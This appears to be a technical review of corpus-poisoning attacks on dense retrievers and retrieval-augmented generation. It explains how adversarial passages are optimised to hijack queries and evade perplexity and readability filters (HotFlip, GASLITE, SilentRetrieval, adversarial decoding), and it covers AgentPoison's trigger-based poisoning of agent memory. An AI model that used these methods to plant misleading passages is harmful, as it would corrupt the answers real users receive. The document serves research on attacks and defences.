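# Readable adversarial passages in dense retrieval: how they are made, how they are detected, and what fluency costs the attacker

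## How retrieval hijacking works and why odd text gives it away

In corpus poisoning, an attacker adds passages to the collection that a search system draws on, so that queries the attacker has chosen return them. The collection may be Wikipedia, a discussion forum, a company's internal files or the open web. The attacker only needs a way to add text, not control over the search software. The attack has become more serious since language models began writing answers from search results, because a planted passage can now shape an answer without the reader ever seeing the passage.

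In 2023 researchers built the first passages meant to capture queries in general, but software could easily recognise them as gibberish. Since then, much of the work has focused on making such passages look like ordinary prose. Researchers still dispute how much retrieval success an attacker gives up for that disguise, and the answer depends on the attacker's target and on what counts as ordinary prose.

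### From query to answer

Older search engines match words. BM25, the standard formula for this, scores a passage by the query words it contains. A dense retriever uses a neural network called an encoder to turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding, and returns the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. *RocketQA* (2020) describes the usual training objective, which is to make a question's embedding more similar to that of a passage that answers it than to those of passages that do not. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) showed that this approach could outperform word matching at finding answers.

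The operator runs the encoder over every passage once and stores the results. When a query arrives, the system embeds only the query, compares it with the stored vectors and returns the *k* best matches. Many retrievers measure similarity by the inner product,

$$\text{sim}(q,p) = E_q(q)^\top E_p(p),$$

where $E_q$ and $E_p$ are the encoders for queries and passages. The inner product grows with the length of the passage's vector as well as with its closeness in direction to the query's. Other retrievers use cosine similarity, which ignores length. In either case a passage's rank depends on its vector alone. Nothing in the procedure checks that the passage is true, or even that it consists of sentences.

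*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) connected a dense retriever to a text generator. It split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words, retrieved the closest chunks for each question and joined them to the question as the generator's input. Current systems do much the same with a chat model, which writes its answer from the retrieved passages in its prompt.

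To change that answer, an attacker must therefore meet two conditions. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls them the retrieval condition (the planted passage must be among the top *k* results) and the generation condition (the language model, given the passage, must produce the attacker's answer). The retrieval condition is measured by the top-k retrieval rate, the share of queries for which at least one adversarial passage (a planted passage worded to rank highly) appears in the first *k* results. For the generation condition, the measure is the answer-manipulation rate, the share of queries for which the model's answer states the attacker's claim. Zou and colleagues count an answer as manipulated if it contains the attacker's chosen answer as a string of text. When they read the answers themselves, their counts differed from the automatic ones by at most eight percentage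 points.

Papers use "attack success rate" both for how often the adversarial passage is retrieved and for how often the answer changes, so a figure of 90% can mean either. Some newer work, such as *SilentRetrieval* (2026), reports both rates.

### The original attack

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, asked whether a handful of passages could capture queries that the attacker had never seen. They took a sample of queries $Q$ and looked for the sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) with the highest average similarity to all of them:

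$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} E_q(q)^\top E_p(a').$$

There are too many 50-token sequences to try them all, so the attack uses a shortcut adapted from *HotFlip* (2017), a method for fooling a classifier by changing individual characters. The shortcut uses the gradient, the direction in which moving a token's vector would raise the similarity fastest. Multiplying the gradient by the vector of every token in the vocabulary gives a quick estimate of how much each possible swap would raise the similarity.

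The search starts from a random passage in the collection. At each step it picks one position, uses the gradient to shortlist replacements, computes the true similarity for each, and inserts the best one. After 5,000 steps, little of the original passage remains. To make several passages, Zhong and colleagues grouped queries with similar embeddings into clusters and built one passage per cluster.

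Against Contriever, a retriever trained without labelled question-and-passage pairs, a single adversarial passage reached the top 20 results for 84.2% of unseen test questions from Natural Questions, a benchmark with a collection of about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. DPR, which is trained on labelled pairs, was much harder to attack. One passage reached the top 20 for none of the questions, and fifty passages did so for 18.8%. With 500 passages, the rate was at least 50% on every single-vector retriever tested. Fifty passages built from Natural Questions also reached the top 20 for 94.1% of the questions put to a collection of financial texts, so the attacker did not need queries from the target's field. However, passages had to be built against the right retriever, because those built against one model almost never worked on another.

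Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, largely confirmed these results. They also cut the time per passage from four hours to 15 minutes by targeting the average embedding of a batch of queries instead of each query in turn. Their measurements suggest that Contriever does so badly because the adversarial passages built against it have unusually long vectors, which raise their inner-product scores for many queries. In one collection, these vectors had length 8.51, compared with 1.69 for ordinary passages. Against Dragon+, a newer retriever, the same procedure lengthened the vectors only from 65.65 to 70.87.

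Attack results on Contriever are thus a poor guide to other retrievers, although many papers report them. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) repeated the attack with 50 passages on three datasets. Top-20 retrieval rates ranged from 89.3% to 99.5% on Contriever. Among embedding models derived from large language models, they ranged from 0.3% to 11.0% on Qwen3 and were zero on all three datasets for GTE.

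The objective contains no term for grammar or word order, so the search produces ungrammatical text. For a cluster of questions about basketball, the search of Zhong and colleagues produced a passage containing "rookie russell arbitration outrageous bull mega litter bulls elk parades". Bulls and Russell are basketball names that plausibly pull the passage's vector towards the topic. The search chose the other words because each raised the score in its position.

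Such a passage can be retrieved without affecting the system's answer. Zou and colleagues planted five of these passages for each target question in Natural Questions and had the system retrieve five. The planted passages took 99% of the places but changed only 1% of the answers. When they planted only a plausible false statement, without wording to aid retrieval, it took 48% of the places and changed 69% of the answers. An attacker who wants both effects has to attach a payload, the part of the passage that carries the claim or instruction, but this makes the passage harder to optimise for retrieval. Zhong and colleagues fixed a conspiracy slogan at the front of the passage and optimised only the rest. The success rate for a single passage on Contriever fell from 84.2% to 11.7%, though ten passages still reached 59.6%.

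### One query, a topic or any query

Attack results are hard to compare without knowing which queries the attacker targeted. A known-query attack targets one question chosen in advance. A topic attack targets all queries on a subject, or all that contain a trigger word such as a brand name, and the attacker has only a sample of them. An any-query attack, like the 2023 attack, targets queries in general.

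Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, ran all three against nine retrievers with a stronger gradient search of their own, always with a fixed payload at the front:

| Setting | Passages planted | Result on MS MARCO (8.8 million web passages) |
|---|---|---|
| Known query | 1 | First result for every sampled query, on all nine retrievers |
| Topic | 10 | In the top ten for more than half of unseen queries on average, on six of nine retrievers |
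| Any query | 100 | In the top ten for 5–20% of unseen queries, on most retrievers |

A single query is an easy target because a passage can be made to resemble it. Pasting the query into the passage, with no optimisation, put the passage in the top ten for 31% to 96% of queries, depending on the retriever. When the target was a topic, the same method failed on every retriever except the Contriever models.

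A single planted passage is hard to rank highly for many different queries. Its average similarity to a set of queries equals its similarity to the average of their vectors, so the attacker is aiming at one point in the middle of the set. Under cosine similarity, if two queries have perpendicular vectors, the best compromise has a similarity of 0.71 to each. With four mutually perpendicular queries the figure drops to 0.5, and with a hundred it is 0.1. A legitimate passage that answers one of those queries does not have to compromise and will usually outrank the planted one. Real queries are not perpendicular, and queries about one subject lie fairly close together, which is why ten passages can cover a topic. Queries in general spread over much more of the space, and each region needs its own passage.

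Retrievers with crowded embedding spaces should therefore be easier to attack, and Ben-Tov and Sharif found this pattern among the models that use cosine similarity. Topic attacks succeeded more often on E5, where even random pairs of texts score as similar, than on MiniLM, whose embeddings are more evenly spread. This is a correlation across a few models, and they leave open whether crowding is the cause. They also found a small version of Qwen3 about as vulnerable to topic attacks as the average retriever in their main test. The low figures for Qwen3 under the 2023 method may therefore be partly due to the weaker search and the harder target, as well as to the model's size.

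The geometry also affects how natural the text can be. An ordinary paragraph can be about one question or subject but not a hundred unrelated ones, so an attacker who wants a natural passage that is retrieved for any query needs a kind of text that hardly exists.

### Perplexity, and what it misses

Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text. The model goes through the text token by token and assigns the token in position $t$ a probability $p_t$, given the tokens before it. For a text of $L$ tokens, perplexity is the $L$-th root of one over the product of these probabilities:

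$$\text{PPL} = \sqrt[L]{\frac{1}{p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_L}}.$$

Suppose the model assigns four tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125. Their product is 1/128, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 128, or about 3.4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 3.4 equally likely tokens. If the last token instead had a probability of 0.0001, the product would be 1/160,000 and the perplexity would be 20.

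One bad token has this much effect only because the text is so short. In a 50-token passage, the same swap would raise perplexity by about 15%, well within the normal variation between passages. Gradient-built passages stand out because nearly all of their tokens are bad.

Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, separated ten of their passages from Wikipedia text almost perfectly. They warned that a later attacker might make the search favor text that a language model scores as likely. *Controlled Generation of Natural Adversarial Documents for Stealthy Retrieval Poisoning* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2024) then measured the gap in GPT-2 perplexity on MS MARCO. Perplexity was below 220 for 99% of the ordinary passages, and the lowest value for any passage built with HotFlip was 1,308.

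A perplexity filter, which removes every passage above some threshold, looked sufficient on those numbers. A threshold of 220 would have caught every HotFlip passage with a false-positive rate (the share of legitimate passages wrongly removed) of 1%. That is still about 88,000 passages in a collection of this size, but the HotFlip passages' perplexity was high enough that the threshold could have been set several times higher, removing fewer legitimate passages. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) still used a GPT-2 perplexity filter as a baseline defence.

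However, the perplexity gap depends on the attack method, and an attacker who accounts for perplexity can close it. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), perplexity barely separated adversarial passages from clean ones on Natural Questions, with an AUC of 0.548, where 0.5 is chance.

Low perplexity also doesn't guarantee that a passage makes sense. Zhang and colleagues built passages only from tokens that GPT-2 ranked among its ten most probable continuations, choosing among them for similarity to the target queries. The results had perplexities in the range of ordinary passages, but one of them, aimed at queries about the Xbox, contains the meaningless words "Is Xbox the new Xbox for Xboxes in a lot". Its perplexity is low because each token is a likely successor to the ones before it, and repetition is easy to predict.

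A text is readable if a person, or a language model asked to read it, judges it understandable. In *Adversarial Decoding*, a later version of the same work, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2024) built a filter that asked a language model to score each passage for readability and removed those with low scores. The Xbox text passes a perplexity filter, but a reader can tell from the first sentence that it is not understandable.

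## Experiments that swap tokens under a fluency penalty

An attacker can lower a passage's perplexity by modifying the 2023 search. The search still swaps tokens and keeps the swaps that bring the passage closer to the target queries, but it also accounts for each swap's effect on perplexity. Such experiments give the most direct evidence of how much retrieval success an attacker loses by making a passage fluent, because a researcher can run the same search under looser and tighter fluency rules and compare the retrieval rates.

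A stronger search does not by itself make adversarial passages more readable. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) improved on HotFlip in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*. At each step, HotFlip considers replacements at one random position in the passage, while their method shortlists replacements across every position. In a collection cut down to 10,000 passages, a single passage built this way reached the retriever ANCE's top 20 for 80.9% of Natural Questions queries, compared with 65.7% for HotFlip. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the output often lacks coherence and is easy to filter out. They suggest adding a coherence constraint to the search, even if the attack then succeeds less often.

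### A likelihood term in the objective

Perplexity usually enters the objective through its logarithm, which turns the product of token probabilities into an average. For a passage $a$ of $L$ tokens,

$$\log \text{PPL}(a) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p_t.$$

A search can subtract a multiple of this quantity from the similarity score as a penalty. It can also reject any text whose perplexity exceeds a limit, or consider only replacement tokens to which the language model assigns a high probability in that position. Most of the attacks below combine two of these methods.

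*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) used a likelihood term in a related attack, on software agents that look up similar past cases in a memory before they act. The attacker plants poisoned cases in the memory, and the attack takes effect when a user's request contains a trigger phrase. An algorithm searches for a phrase that moves any request containing it into an otherwise empty region of the embedding space, where the poisoned cases are the nearest neighbours. It uses gradients to shortlist tokens for the phrase, then samples from the shortlist, favouring tokens that keep the whole request probable under GPT-2.

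Chen and colleagues ran the search with and without this coherence term. They counted a retrieval as successful only if every retrieved case was poisoned. For a driving agent, the term cut the average perplexity of the requests from 36.6 to 14.8, and the success rate fell from 83.5% to 80.0%. For a question-answering agent, perplexity fell from 81.8 to 76.6 and the success rate from 67.7% to 65.5%. For an agent that handles health records, perplexity fell from 955 to 505, but the success rate rose from 95.4% to 98.9%.

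The fluency penalty made the attack at most 3.5 percentage points less effective in these tests, but the attacker had an advantage that corpus poisoning doesn't offer. The trigger phrase changes the query as well as the planted text, so the attacker can choose where in the embedding space the two end up close together. In corpus poisoning, users write their own queries, and the attacker has to move the passage's embedding close to theirs. The trigger phrases were also only two to six tokens long, so the perplexity figures mostly reflect the ordinary request around them.

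### Two models, two tokenizers

A search that uses gradients from both a retriever and a language model cannot simply add them together, because each model has its own tokenizer. If the retriever's tokenizer keeps "basketball" whole and the language model's splits it into "basket" and "ball", every token after that word has a different position in the two lists. The two gradients for the tenth token, for example, would then concern different pieces of text. The candidate replacements also come from different vocabularies.

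For their GASLITE search, Ben-Tov and Sharif removed the tokenizer mismatch by training a new GPT-2 with the tokenizer of BERT, the language model from which most of their retrievers derive. Both models then use the same tokens, so their gradients line up position by position. This requires a training run for each new tokenizer. The new GPT-2 also differs from the standard one that a defender might use as a filter, so the two may score some passages differently.

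*SilentRetrieval* keeps the standard GPT-2 and approximates how each retriever token affects perplexity. It splits the current text again with GPT-2's tokenizer, computes each GPT-2 token's effect on perplexity, and adds up those effects over the text that each retriever token covers. The search uses this estimate to help choose which edits to try. It then writes out each edited passage in full, and each model scores the passage with its own tokenizer. An error in the estimate can make the search overlook a good edit, but it cannot change the final scores of the edits it tries.

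A passage with low perplexity under one language model may have high perplexity under another, because models assign different probabilities to the same text. *SilentRetrieval* found a rank correlation of 0.84 between perplexity under GPT-2 and under the larger Llama-2-7B on a sample of 500 documents. Of the passages that met the GPT-2 limit, 91.3% also met the corresponding limit for Llama.

Tokenization can weaken these attacks even without a fluency penalty. The search edits a list of tokens, but the attacker can plant only text, which the retriever tokenizes again. Some lists of BERT tokens change when they are joined into text and retokenized, which changes the passage's embedding. GASLITE discards such candidates during the search, and removing this check lowered its success rate by about ten percentage points in one test. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's known-query tests, the 2023 method did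 worse on some retrievers than pasting the query into the passage, and they attribute much of its weakness in those tests to this problem.

### GASLITE's fluent variants

GASLITE leaves the payload fixed and optimises a suffix, normally of 100 tokens, towards the average embedding of the attacker's sample queries, $\bar{q}$. In each round the search estimates the effect of possible swaps by averaging gradients over many slightly altered copies of the suffix, since the gradient at any one text is a noisy guide. It then works through several positions in turn, testing the shortlisted tokens at each and keeping the best. In the fluent version, the quantity to maximise becomes

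$$\text{sim}(\bar{q}, E(a)) - 0.025 \,\log \text{PPL}(a).$$

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested three ways of getting past a perplexity filter. The first uses this penalty and also restricts replacements to the top 1% of tokens in the language model's ranking, so its results don't isolate the effect of the penalty. The second drops the penalty and keeps only the token restriction. The third leaves the objective unchanged and shortens the suffix from 100 tokens to 10.

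Shortening the suffix works because perplexity is an average over the whole passage. If a natural payload of 25 tokens with a perplexity of 30 is followed by 100 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 2,000, the whole passage has a perplexity of about 860. With only 10 tokens of equally improbable gibberish, the passage's perplexity is about 100, which is within the ordinary range that Zhang and colleagues measured on MS MARCO.

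Ben-Tov and Sharif tested the retriever E5 on eight topics, including Harry Potter, mortgages and vaccines, planting ten passages per topic in MS MARCO. Without any fluency rule or filter, the passages reached the top ten for an average of 70.35% of unseen queries. They then applied a filter whose threshold was the highest perplexity of any ordinary passage, so that it removed no legitimate text. The filter was effective against the unconstrained passages, but all three fluent variants kept most of their success and did better than older attacks had done with no filter. The exact rates appear only in a chart, and "most" of 70% could mean anything above 35%, so the experiment shows that fluent topic attacks work but gives only a rough idea of how much success an attacker loses by making the passages fluent.

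The threshold was also lenient. The most improbable legitimate passage in a collection of millions is probably very improbable, so a filter that lets it through will let through many other improbable passages. A stricter threshold would probably catch more of the passages with short suffixes. The passages built with the penalty would be harder to catch, because Ben-Tov and Sharif chose the weight of 0.025 to bring their perplexity close to the average for ordinary text. When they raised the weight, similarity to the target queries declined moderately.

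Few readers would mistake the results for ordinary prose. One of the penalised passages about Harry Potter ends, "He has just been learning how to fly and fly people." The passage is nearly grammatical and its vocabulary suits the topic, but its sentences don't make sense together. A ten-token suffix for the same topic is just a list of associated words: "So wizard tickets ideally ages Radcliffe trilogy typically 194 movies".

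### A simulated perfect attack

A retrieval rate can be low because the search failed to find good wording or because no passage could have been close enough to all the queries. To separate these causes, Ben-Tov and Sharif simulated an attack that skips the wording. They averaged the embeddings of each cluster of sample queries, placed that vector directly in the index as if it were a passage, and counted how many unseen queries returned it. A search would get the same result if it could write a text whose embedding matched its target exactly.

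For topic attacks with ten passages, GASLITE achieved most of the simulated rate on every retriever. Any-query attacks with 100 passages on MS MARCO gave a more mixed picture:

| Retriever | GASLITE, top-ten rate | Simulated perfect attack |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 93.6% | 96.1% |
| E5 | 9.5% | 47.1% |
| MiniLM | 0.9% | 1.3% |

On MiniLM, wording hardly matters, because even the ideal vectors reach only 1.3% of queries. On E5, the ideal vectors do five times as well as the text, so a better search could still gain a great deal. A fluency rule restricts the wording further, which can lower the attack's success only slightly on MiniLM but could make an already difficult search harder on E5. However, Ben-Tov and Sharif tested their fluent variants only on topics.

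The simulation gives an upper bound on average similarity, which the search maximises, but an attack can in principle exceed the simulation's retrieval rate. That rate is the share of queries for which the passage ranks above its competitors, and the average embedding doesn't necessarily maximise it. If two target queries are close together and a third is far away, the average may be too far from all three to be retrieved, while a passage close to the first two could be retrieved for both. Grouping the queries differently might also raise the rate. For retrievers that use the inner product, the simulation sets each vector's length to the 99th percentile of ordinary passages. Real attacks can produce longer vectors, and GASLITE beat the simulation this way on one version of Contriever.

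### SilentRetrieval's two stages

*SilentRetrieval* takes on the easier task of capturing one known query per passage, and adds the harder one of changing the system's answer. Its first stage begins with the passage that already ranks first for the target query, adjusted to about 100 tokens. Such a passage is fluent and on topic before the search has touched it. The search then looks for edits that maximise

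$$\text{sim}(E(q), E(a)) - 0.1 \,\max(0,\ \text{PPL}(a) - 50).$$

At each step, the search picks the three positions where the gradient is largest and tries replacements for all three together. Keeping the text natural often requires changing several words at once, because a new noun may not fit the old adjective or verb. A search that changes one word at a time will reject the noun before it can fix the words around it. The search scores each combination on the finished text and takes the best one. If that combination's perplexity exceeds 50, the passage stays unchanged. This limit is just above the 95th percentile for ordinary Natural Questions passages (48.6), whose mean perplexity is 28.4.

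In the second stage, a language model writes candidate sentences to state the attacker's claim in the style of the passage. Automatic checks reject sentences that don't imply the claim, stray from the passage's subject, or push the whole text over the limit. The best remaining sentence goes at the end of the passage.

The penalties in the two attacks have similar forms but behave very differently. The table gives the similarity that a passage must gain to make up for a rise in perplexity, using natural logarithms for GASLITE:

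| Rise in perplexity | Cost in GASLITE | Cost in *SilentRetrieval* |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 40 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 50 to 60 | 0.005 | 1.0 |
| 50 to 100 | 0.017 | 5.0 |

In Ben-Tov and Sharif's known-query tests on Contriever, the retriever that *SilentRetrieval* attacks, an unrelated payload had an average similarity of 0.46 to the target query, and adding the query itself raised that to 1.41. The penalty for going ten points over the perplexity limit is therefore larger than the similarity gained by adding the whole query. In practice the penalty is almost a hard limit, and the search rejects texts above 50 anyway. Below the limit the penalty has no effect, so a text with a perplexity of 49 is as acceptable as one with a perplexity of 20.

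GASLITE's penalty applies at every level of perplexity, and a larger improvement in fluency can offset a larger loss of similarity. A swap that raises similarity by 0.01 improves the score if it raises perplexity by less than about 49%. Cutting a passage's perplexity from 1,000 to 50 makes up for a 0.075 loss in similarity. On E5, that is slightly less than the gap between a passage with the query pasted in (0.88) and one that GASLITE has optimised without a fluency constraint (0.97).

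### How it compares with other attacks

*SilentRetrieval* tested its attack and four others with one planted passage per query. Contriever retrieved the passages, Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the answers, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer endorsed the attacker's claim. The Natural Questions collection was reduced to 361,000 passages. One of the four other attacks, Joint-GCG, uses gradients from the retriever and the answering model together and has no fluency term.

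| Attack | Top-ten rate | Answer-manipulation rate | Mean perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 72.3% | 38.4% | 847.2 |
| Zou and colleagues | 78.6% | 48.2% | 412.6 |
| GASLITE | 76.8% | 44.1% | 38.6 |
| Joint-GCG | 81.2% | 62.8% | 156.3 |
| *SilentRetrieval* | 84.6% | 57.5% | 32.4 |

On the full MS MARCO collection, its top-ten rate was 81.3%, again the highest of the five, at a mean perplexity of 33.1. The most fluent attack in the table is also retrieved most often, which, taken at face value, suggests that fluency does not reduce retrieval. Joint-GCG changes more answers, but its perplexity is almost five times as high.

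This ranking is weak evidence about the effect of fluency, however. The attacks differ in their starting text, search method and payload as well as in their fluency rules. *SilentRetrieval* also reimplemented all four rival attacks, and its versions may be weaker than the originals. Unconstrained GASLITE, as Ben-Tov and Sharif ran it, ranked first for every sampled MS MARCO query, but the fluent reimplementation reached the top ten for only 72.1% of queries in the same collection. The fluency constraint and the reimplementation may each account for some of that gap, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

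The table also omits the simple method of pasting the query into the passage. On Contriever, this method had a 96% top-ten rate in Ben-Tov and Sharif's MS MARCO tests, well above the 81.3% for *SilentRetrieval*, although the payloads and query samples differ. An attacker who knows the exact query may therefore not need gradients on Contriever.

### What the token swaps contribute

*SilentRetrieval* starts from a passage that would already rank first, so its retrieval rate is informative only after the false claim is added. When the second stage added a sentence with that claim and no tokens had been swapped first, the passage ranked in the top ten for only 38.2% of queries. The sentence was on topic, but the retriever embeds the passage as a whole, and the addition moved the vector far enough to lose the ranking for most queries. Swapping tokens first raised the rate by 46 percentage points,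 to 84.6%, and increased mean perplexity only from 26.1 to 32.4. Changing one token at a time instead of three gave a rate of 79.8%.

Some other results in this ablation are hard to reconcile. The optimised passage has a top-ten rate of exactly 84.6% whether it has no payload, a payload from a fixed template or one written to fit. *SilentRetrieval* attributes this to all three sharing the same optimised passage. But if one added sentence can push an unoptimised passage down the ranking, it should change the outcome for at least a few of the 3,452 queries. The rate without a payload is also oddly low. The search begins with the top-ranked passage and rewards further similarity, so nearly all of these passages should still be in the top ten, even if adjusting their length lowered some by a few places. The 84.6% may describe the passages before the payload was added, in which case the rate for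 the finished passages would be lower.

The answer-manipulation rate also overstates the payload's effect. Optimised passages without the false claim still produced answers that the judge counted as endorsing that claim for 21.3% of queries, so only about 36 of the 57.5 percentage points can be attributed to the payload.

### The price of a lower limit

The cleanest measurement of what fluency costs comes from changing the perplexity limit and leaving everything else alone. *SilentRetrieval* did this on Natural Questions:

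| Perplexity limit | Mean perplexity | Top-ten rate | Answer-manipulation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24.7 | 76.3% | 49.2% |
| 50 | 32.4 | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| 80 | 53.7 | 87.9% | 59.1% |

Tightening the limit from 80 to 50 lowered the retrieval rate by 3.3 percentage points, and going from 50 to 30 lowered the rate by another 8.3. The margin of error on each rate is between 1.5 and 2 points, so the second drop is clearly real and the first is less certain. At the strictest setting, the adversarial passages had a perplexity of 24.7, below the ordinary passages' average of 28.4, and still reached the top ten for three queries in four. A perplexity filter strict enough to catch them would also remove a large share of the legitimate collection.

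The experiment included no run without a limit, but its figures still bound how much the limits reduced the attack's success. Because the success rate cannot exceed 100%, a limit of 50 lowered it by at most 15.4 points, and a limit of 30 by at most 23.7. The actual reductions are probably smaller, since the gain from loosening the limit was already shrinking between 50 and 80. If the rates do describe passages without their payloads, these bounds would not apply to the finished passages.

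These figures are for a case that favours the attacker, with one known query, a retriever that is unusually easy to attack, and a starting passage that already answers the question. In a separate run, starting from a random passage on the same topic lowered the top-ten rate by 6.3 points, and starting from a random passage in the collection lowered it by 22.1. The number of queries mattered more. A single passage optimised for two related queries had a top-ten rate of 76.3%, and one optimised for five had a rate of 58.4%, which is 26 points below the single-query rate at the same perplexity limit. Tightening the limit from 80 to 30 lowered the rate by less than half as much.

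## Experiments that generate the passage with a language model's decoder

An attacker can generate the passage from left to right with a language model, using the retriever only to pick, from the most likely next tokens at each position, the one that brings the text closest to the target queries. The passage comes out fluent because the choice is limited to likely tokens. Swapping tokens in a finished text, by contrast, repeatedly breaks the grammar and requires repairs.

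The best token for one position may lead to a poor sentence, so these attacks usually use beam search, which keeps several unfinished drafts, extends each with several possible tokens, scores the results and keeps only the best. The number of drafts it keeps is the beam width. A wider beam takes longer but is less likely to discard a draft that would have turned out well.

### Semantic collisions

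Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020), in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, tested an early form of this idea. A semantic collision is a text that a model scores as similar to another text with an unrelated meaning. One of their targets was Birch, a search system that finds 1,000 candidate articles by word matching and then re-ranks them with BERT. Birch's BERT model reads the query together with each sentence instead of comparing stored embeddings, so Birch is not a dense retriever. For 50 queries, Song and colleagues inserted collisions into irrelevant news articles ranked between 900 and 1,000. The collisions could not contain the query's own words or the words the model rated most similar to the query.

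Their unconstrained search ignores fluency and uses gradients to find the words with the highest similarity score. The two constrained variants maximise

$$(1-\beta)\,S(q,c) + \beta \log P(c),$$

where $S(q,c)$ is the similarity score for query $q$ and text $c$, $P(c)$ is the probability that a language model assigns to the text, and $\beta$ sets how much fluency counts.

The regularised variant keeps the unconstrained search and adds an approximation of the likelihood term. It also fills part of the text with only the most common English words. Repeating these words lowers perplexity but makes the text even harder to read. One output ends in a long run of "of".

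The natural variant generates the passage from left to right. At each position, a language model predicts the next word, and a few gradient steps shift that prediction towards the query. A beam search then ranks the most likely words by the combined score.

| Search | Articles moved into Birch's top 10 | Into its top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 0.0% | 16.5% |
| Unconstrained | 49.9% | 86.7% |
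| Regularised | 20.6% | 69.7% |
| Natural | 12.3% | 60.6% |

Using natural text cut the top-ten rate by three quarters. The drop was much smaller in a test with a model that works like a dense retriever. The model embeds a conversation and about 20 possible replies, then picks the reply most similar to the conversation. The collision ranked first in 99.8% of conversations without a constraint, 92.9% with the regularised variant and 86.0% with the natural variant. However, outranking 20 replies is far easier than outranking a large collection.

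Song and colleagues suggest that search topics are short and narrow, which leaves few natural sentences to choose from. Their ban on related words probably reduced the choice further. An attacker without that ban would use the word "Xbox" to capture queries about the Xbox.

Both variants need the target model's gradients and a language model that shares its vocabulary, which Song and colleagues had to train where none existed. *COLD Decoding* (2022) also relies on gradients but optimises the whole text at once. It starts from a "soft" sequence, which holds a score for every token at every position. At each step, it adjusts those scores to satisfy several weighted constraints and adds random noise. It turns the scores into words only at the end. When Zhang and colleagues made embedding similarity one of the constraints, the original method produced no useful text. They removed the noise and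 used a beam search for the final conversion, as Song and colleagues had done, but the passages still performed poorly.

### How adversarial decoding works

Zhang and colleagues' own method, adversarial decoding, uses no gradients. In the 2024 version, they generate whole passages and test whether a retriever returns them. They attach a payload in the 2026 version and also measure its effect on the system's answers.

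The search first prompts a language model to write about the target subject. For each draft, the model proposes the ten most likely next tokens. The search appends each token to a separate copy of the draft, embeds the result with the retriever, and computes $s_{\text{sim}}(a)$, its average cosine similarity to a sample of target queries.

With this score alone, the search produces fluent nonsense such as the "Xbox for Xboxes" passage. Adversarial decoding therefore adds a readability score. A second call to a language model asks whether the draft is readable, yes or no. The bare answer is of little use to the search, because adding one token rarely changes it. The search instead reads the model's logits, the raw numbers from which the model calculates the probability of each answer:

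$$s_{\text{read}}(a) = \frac{z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}}{z_{\text{yes}} + z_{\text{no}}}.$$

Suppose the logits are 20 for "yes" and 18 for "no". The score is 2/38, or about 0.05. If the next token reverses them, the score drops to about −0.05. The same reversal would take the probability of "yes" from 88% to 12%, a swing that would probably outweigh the differences in similarity between drafts. Zhang and colleagues found that probabilities changed too abruptly and made the search perform worse. The 2024 prompt asks whether the text is unintelligible, and the score rewards "no", but otherwise that score differs only in scale and by a constant.

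The search ranks every draft by a weighted sum of the two scores,

$$s(a) = s_{\text{sim}}(a) + \lambda\, s_{\text{read}}(a),$$

discards all but the best few, and starts again with the next token, until the text is about 30 tokens long. In the 2026 version, the readability score stops rising above a small positive value. Once a draft is readable enough, only similarity can improve its rank.

Every draft is ordinary text, so the attacker needs only the retriever's embedding of it, not the weights that computing a gradient would require. The beam search tries each candidate token and compares the results. With 50 drafts and ten candidate tokens for each, it embeds 500 texts per position, or about 16,000 for a 32-token passage. Zhang and colleagues generated a passage in under two minutes on one graphics processor, using the narrower beam of the 2026 version. The language model and the retriever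 can also use different tokenizers, because each receives plain text and splits it itself.

The attacker can use an open language model to propose tokens and judge readability. They also need to embed arbitrary text with the retriever they are attacking, since these passages rarely work on a different one. They can do this if the embedding model is open for anyone to download or query, but not if they have only a search page that shows ranked results.

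### Trigger words

The 2024 version tested the method on ten trigger words and names, such as "Spotify" and "LeBron James". Zhang and colleagues put each trigger in front of ordinary MS MARCO queries, used 128 of these to build a single passage, and tested it on 100 others with Contriever. They compared the full method with a fluency-only version that omits the readability score, and with several baselines:

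| Method | Beam width | Top 1 | Top 10 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sentence repeating the trigger | – | 2% | 8% | 22% |
| COLD, modified | 10 | 11% | 22% | 43% |
| HotFlip | 10 | 55% | 69% | 86% |
| Fluency only | 10 | 38% | 63% | 85% |
| Fluency only | 50 | 53% | 73% | 90% |
| Fluency and readability | 10 | 31% | 57% | 84% |
| Fluency and readability | 50 | 37% | 64% | 88% |

With the wider beam, the fluency-only passages did about as well as HotFlip's gibberish. Adding readability lowered the top-1 rate by 16 percentage points, the top-10 rate by 9 and the top-100 rate by 2. A readable passage often loses first place without falling far. That loss matters less to an attacker if the target system passes five or ten results to a language model.

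The decoder compares less favourably with HotFlip at equal beam widths. With a width of ten, requiring fluency alone lowered success at the top rank by 17 points, and requiring both fluency and readability lowered it by 24. HotFlip might also have improved with a wider beam, but equal widths don't mean equal effort, because HotFlip's beam holds edited versions of a complete text.

Some of the 16-point loss attributed to readability may come from a change of model, because the fluency-only version drew its tokens from GPT-2 and the full method drew them from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. Zhang and colleagues did run Llama without the readability score, but they reported only how easily a filter caught the resulting passages, not their retrieval rates.

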